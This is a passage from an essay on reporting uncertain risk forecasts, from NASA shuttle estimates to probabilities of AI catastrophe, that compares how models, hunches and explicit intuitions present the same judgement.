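NASA also put too much trust in a formula. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case a third of the way through a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Feynman saw little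 wrong with NASA's formula for predicting erosion except "believing the answer". The formula came from fitting a curve to data, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high.

His own estimate of the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent", and he added that it was difficult to be more accurate. He also showed some of his reasoning. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period, so he guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since each engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, that was a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He made his intuition explicit, so readers could see both the data and the guess.

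The shuttle's flight record before the accident could not have settled the argument. The first 24 flights all succeeded, which had a 79% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 100 and was almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000. Those successes therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. But over the full programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate Big Think gives as roughly 1.5%. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million.

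The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. According to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), the result for the first flight was 1 in 12, and the risk fell little before *Challenger*'s last flight. Benjamin and colleagues add that a detailed analysis just before that flight would have given only about a fifth of the true risk, because it would have missed dangers that later accidents revealed. These are also model results, and they benefit from hindsight, but they suggest that NASA could have honestly reported its best calculation and still given the astronauts a figure that was much too low.

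Replacing the managers' number with "the engineers' number" would also have hidden a disagreement among the engineers. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a risk of 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. A fair summary would have included all three estimates with their sources.

### What readers assume

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the trouble with AI forecasts comes from how people read them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, so that the numbers add only an impression of rigour.

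Some experiments support the worry. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one of which included an added equation that made no sense in context. Participants tended to rate that abstract more highly, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues, found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that its author is confident. Neither experiment involved AI forecasts, but a policymaker without technical training who sees pages of equations may well react the same way.

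An author can add a warning, but Lifland feared that a disclaimer on the AI 2027 forecast would lead some readers to dismiss it. The best evidence on this fear comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). They ran five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (Nuffield Foundation, *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*). Some people saw a figure alone, and others saw it with a numerical range or a statement that it was uncertain.

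People who were shown the uncertainty noticed it and had less confidence in the figure, as an honest author should want. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that they did not lose trust in the figure's source, but the paper itself reports a small fall in trust, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Lifland's fear therefore looks exaggerated, and a forecaster who wants to keep readers' trust should probably give a range instead of a vague warning. Van der Bles also points out that if people later find out that an author presented a rough estimate as exact, they may resent the author.

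But these experiments used facts such as official statistics, for which statisticians can often calculate a margin of error. When Davidson gave 1% to 18% as a plausible range for the probability of human-level AI by 2036, he was reporting which inputs he found reasonable. A reader used to opinion polls could easily mistake this range for a margin of error and conclude that somebody had measured the uncertainty. Giving a range discourages people from relying on the exact number, but a forecaster also needs to explain in words that the range is itself a judgement.

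### What a government owes the people it restricts

Feynman thought NASA had a duty to be frank with the citizens who paid for it, so that they could decide how to use their limited resources. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecaster's probability has to explain it to the public, and can do so only if the forecaster has explained it first.

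They think this matters most when a policy imposes a large burden that falls much more heavily on some people than others. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative risk. If they asked why and were told only that "experts say 10%", they couldn't examine the reasoning.

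Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions. They accept that forecasters might underestimate the danger, but they leave that possibility aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. They require less evidence for less burdensome policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, and recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

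Critics are right that a bare probability is a poor justification, but so is a bare statement that the danger is "grave" or "remote". Their argument therefore supports requiring reasons, but not preferring words to numbers. An official who estimates a probability of 10% and sets out the evidence for it gives citizens something to examine. Some reasonable people may still reject that evidence, but the same is true of many ordinary policies, and a government that waited for all of them to agree could do very little.

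The principle also covers only one kind of imposition. If AI is dangerous, a government that leaves developers alone allows them to put other people at risk, and those people could reasonably ask for an explanation too. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related objection. The reader thought that if policies should be helpful when the risk is negligible, they should also be helpful when it is high. The essay also says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about that risk.

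Alexander calls a similar mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy": arguing that nobody can predict what a new technology will do, then acting as if this meant that everything will be fine. Complete uncertainty would support that conclusion no more than the opposite one. It doesn't favour a ban either, so a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do.

Forecasters also reply that officials can learn from how an estimate would change as well as from its size. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down a national power grid at 1%. A worried forecaster puts these chances at 10% and 80%. If the attack happens, each person's new estimate of catastrophe can be at most the old one divided by the probability they gave to the attack. The sceptic's estimate can therefore rise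 as much as a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, while the worried forecaster's can rise only to 12.5%, because she already expected the attack. An official couldn't work this out from knowing only that one of them was worried.

This is a good reason to collect probabilities, but it doesn't explain to a citizen why the worried forecaster started at 10%.

### How much proof does a wild claim need?

People often react to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinarily good evidence. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, shared this reaction at first and tried to make it testable. He suggests that "that's too wild" usually means there is a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it very unlikely. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, the simple view is that almost no new companies become Google. That gives a prior, and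 the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome it.

Karnofsky thought there was about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a two in three chance by 2100. He also gave a 15% to 30% chance that this century would be the most important in history. The table compares these claims with some of the priors he discusses. The last column, calculated with Bayes' rule, shows how many times more likely the evidence would have to be if the claim were true than if it were false.

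| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's estimate | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important century, out of tens of millions | 1 in 10 million | 15% | 1.8 million times |
| Most important century, allowing for how early in history we live | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | about 180 times |
| Transformative AI by 2100, from the length of AI research so far | 20% | 67% | 8 times |
| Transformative AI by 2060, from the length of AI research so far | 13% | 50% | about 7 times |

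The burden therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. Nobody could meet the burden in the first row with arguments about AI, but a few pieces of fairly ordinary evidence might be enough for the last two rows. Karnofsky moves from the first row to the second by pointing out that if civilisation lasts for billions of years, we live very near its beginning, when the most influential events are more likely. He adds that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. The lower rows use Davidson's semi-informative priors.

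These points are reasonable, but they depend on the choice of reference class. Someone who finds the long view of history more relevant than the short history of AI research will still think Karnofsky has a great deal to prove. He discloses that three of the four analyses he relies on came from his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, which is a possible source of bias.

Karnofsky also objects to rules for rejecting every claim of this kind, such as refusing to believe anything that sounds wild or lacks expert consensus. Some people, at some time, will live in the most important century, and such a rule would almost guarantee that they failed to notice. He concludes that a well-researched estimate can be credible even if it involves a lot of guesswork. A defender of the rule could answer that it would be right in every other century and would spare people many false alarms. Whether the rule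 is worth following depends on how much harm the false alarms would do and how bad it would be to miss the real one.

Karnofsky is discussing what people should believe, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing what a government may do, so he could be right without refuting them. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should normally vote to acquit, but that would be ample reason for the police to keep investigating. Similarly, a 10% chance of catastrophe that rests mostly on judgement might justify requiring AI companies to report accidents, but not banning their products.

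### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies report uncertain judgements under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which matches phrases to ranges of probability, much as Kent's chart did. It also separates likelihood, the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, the strength of the basis for that judgement. Analysts may not put the two in the same sentence, because a reader who sees "high confidence" next to "unlikely" could easily mix them up.

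The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar system, but its phrases have different meanings. It bases confidence on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much experts agree.

| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An official who reads both kinds of report could understandably be confused, and the public does no better. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's phrases for probability. Participants took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers improved when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase in the sentence, so the simplest remedy is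 to print the range every time.

Separating likelihood from confidence is useful for AI because the two can differ so widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who divide confidence into three parts: how good the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how far new information could move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two. Someone could agree with them and still estimate the risk at 10%, provided she also said she had low confidence in that estimate.

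Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND report on human-level AI, state their confidence in different kinds of evidence without giving likelihoods. They offer no definitive date because they think such precision would be misleading. They rate robustness "high" for trends in computing power and investment and for the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, "medium" for the continuation of scaling laws, and "low" for predictions of specific years. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

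This is a helpful warning against planning around a single year. But a government choosing between a two-year and a ten-year programme still needs some idea of how likely an early arrival is, which the ratings don't provide. The ratings are also judgements. Sarma and colleagues list sources for most of them but give no rule that would let someone else arrive at "high" rather than "medium".

The report is unusually frank about having been written with language models. It lists the faults its reviewers had to correct, including invented citations and drafts that made sources sound more confident than they were. Human authors can easily make that last mistake too when they summarise someone else's hedged estimate and leave out the hedge.

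Forecasters could also borrow a convention from engineers. Benjamin and colleagues propose reporting a calculated risk together with a separate margin for dangers that nobody has recognised. They estimate the size of this margin from history. For the shuttle just before the *Challenger* flight, the total risk was about five times the known risk. For early Soviet rockets of the Soyuz family the factor was about ten, and for the American Delta, which used parts already proven on an earlier rocket, it was about one. Three commercial reactors have melted down in about 15,000 years of combined operation worldwide, roughly four times the rate that Rasmussen's team predicted for American plants. Reporting the margin separately lets readers see how much of the final figure was calculated and how much is an allowance for ignorance. These cases can't be used to set the size of the allowance for AI,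 since they all concern machines with long records of failure.

"Reasoning transparency", which Luke Muehlhauser described for Open Philanthropy in 2017, is the convention that best fits a written forecast. He asks authors to begin with a summary of their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support it has. The support might be a study the author has read closely, an expert's remark in conversation or just a general impression. Authors can follow this advice without finding better evidence, because they only need to describe accurately the evidence they have.

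Forecasts about AI also need a date and some indication of what would change them. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts first published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year because AI was advancing too quickly for an annual report. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make people reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks by itself, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They don't want these signs to trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and governments did not change their policies dramatically after any of them.

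### One judgement written three ways

This example and its numbers are invented. In January 2027 an analyst wants to predict when AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers. The best systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, and this length has been doubling about every six months. She guesses that replacing the engineers would require AI that can complete tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work. Getting from 10 hours to 160 takes four doublings, or two years.

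She could report this as the output of a model:

> Our model projects that AI will be able to replace software engineers in January 2029.

Or she could report it as a hunch:

> It feels to me as though AI will be able to replace software engineers in a couple of years.

Or she could write an explicit intuition:

> I think there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to replace software engineers by January 2029, and an 80% chance that it will first be able to between the start of 2028 and the end of 2032. Both the date and the range are my judgement. I started by calculating from the length of tasks AI can do, which is now 10 hours and has been doubling every six months. I guessed that replacing engineers would take 160-hour tasks. The date depends most on that guess, since 40 hours would give January 2028 and 640 hours would give January 2030. I allowed extra time at the late end because the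 tests leave out working with colleagues. If AI still can't do 20-hour tasks in January 2028, I will move my date to 2031 or later.

The model version is the most misleading of the three, even though every statement in it could be true. It gives a month, which suggests far more accuracy than the analyst has, and it leaves out that she guessed the number the date mainly depends on. Readers can check the date only by waiting until 2029. If she published the code, an expert might find the 160-hour figure in it, but would still have to work out that nobody had measured it.

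Stating the date as a hunch is more honest about where it came from, and a reader who knows the analyst's record might find it useful. But "a couple of years" is too vague to mark as right or wrong, and a hunch gives no reasons to dispute, so someone who disagrees can only report a different feeling.

With the explicit version, a reader can look up the 10 hours and the doubling time, redo the arithmetic, and replace the 160 hours with a number she finds more plausible. If she thinks it should be 640, she can see that this changes the forecast by a year. In January 2028 she can check how long the tasks have become and whether the analyst kept her promise. The promise is reasonable because, if the length had not doubled in a year, reaching 160 hours would require more than three further doublings at a year or more each, which would take until at least 2031.

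She still can't check whether 160 hours is right, or whether the analyst chose it because the analyst already believed the answer was 2029. She could check even less of an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because most of its inputs would be like the 160 hours rather than the 10.

The explicit version is also much longer, so a newspaper or a minister's briefing will probably keep only the date. The analyst can write a short version herself: "Probably around 2029, but this is a judgement, and it could easily be 2028 or 2032." This is no longer than the model's projection, and anyone who quotes it in full will also report that the date is a judgement.
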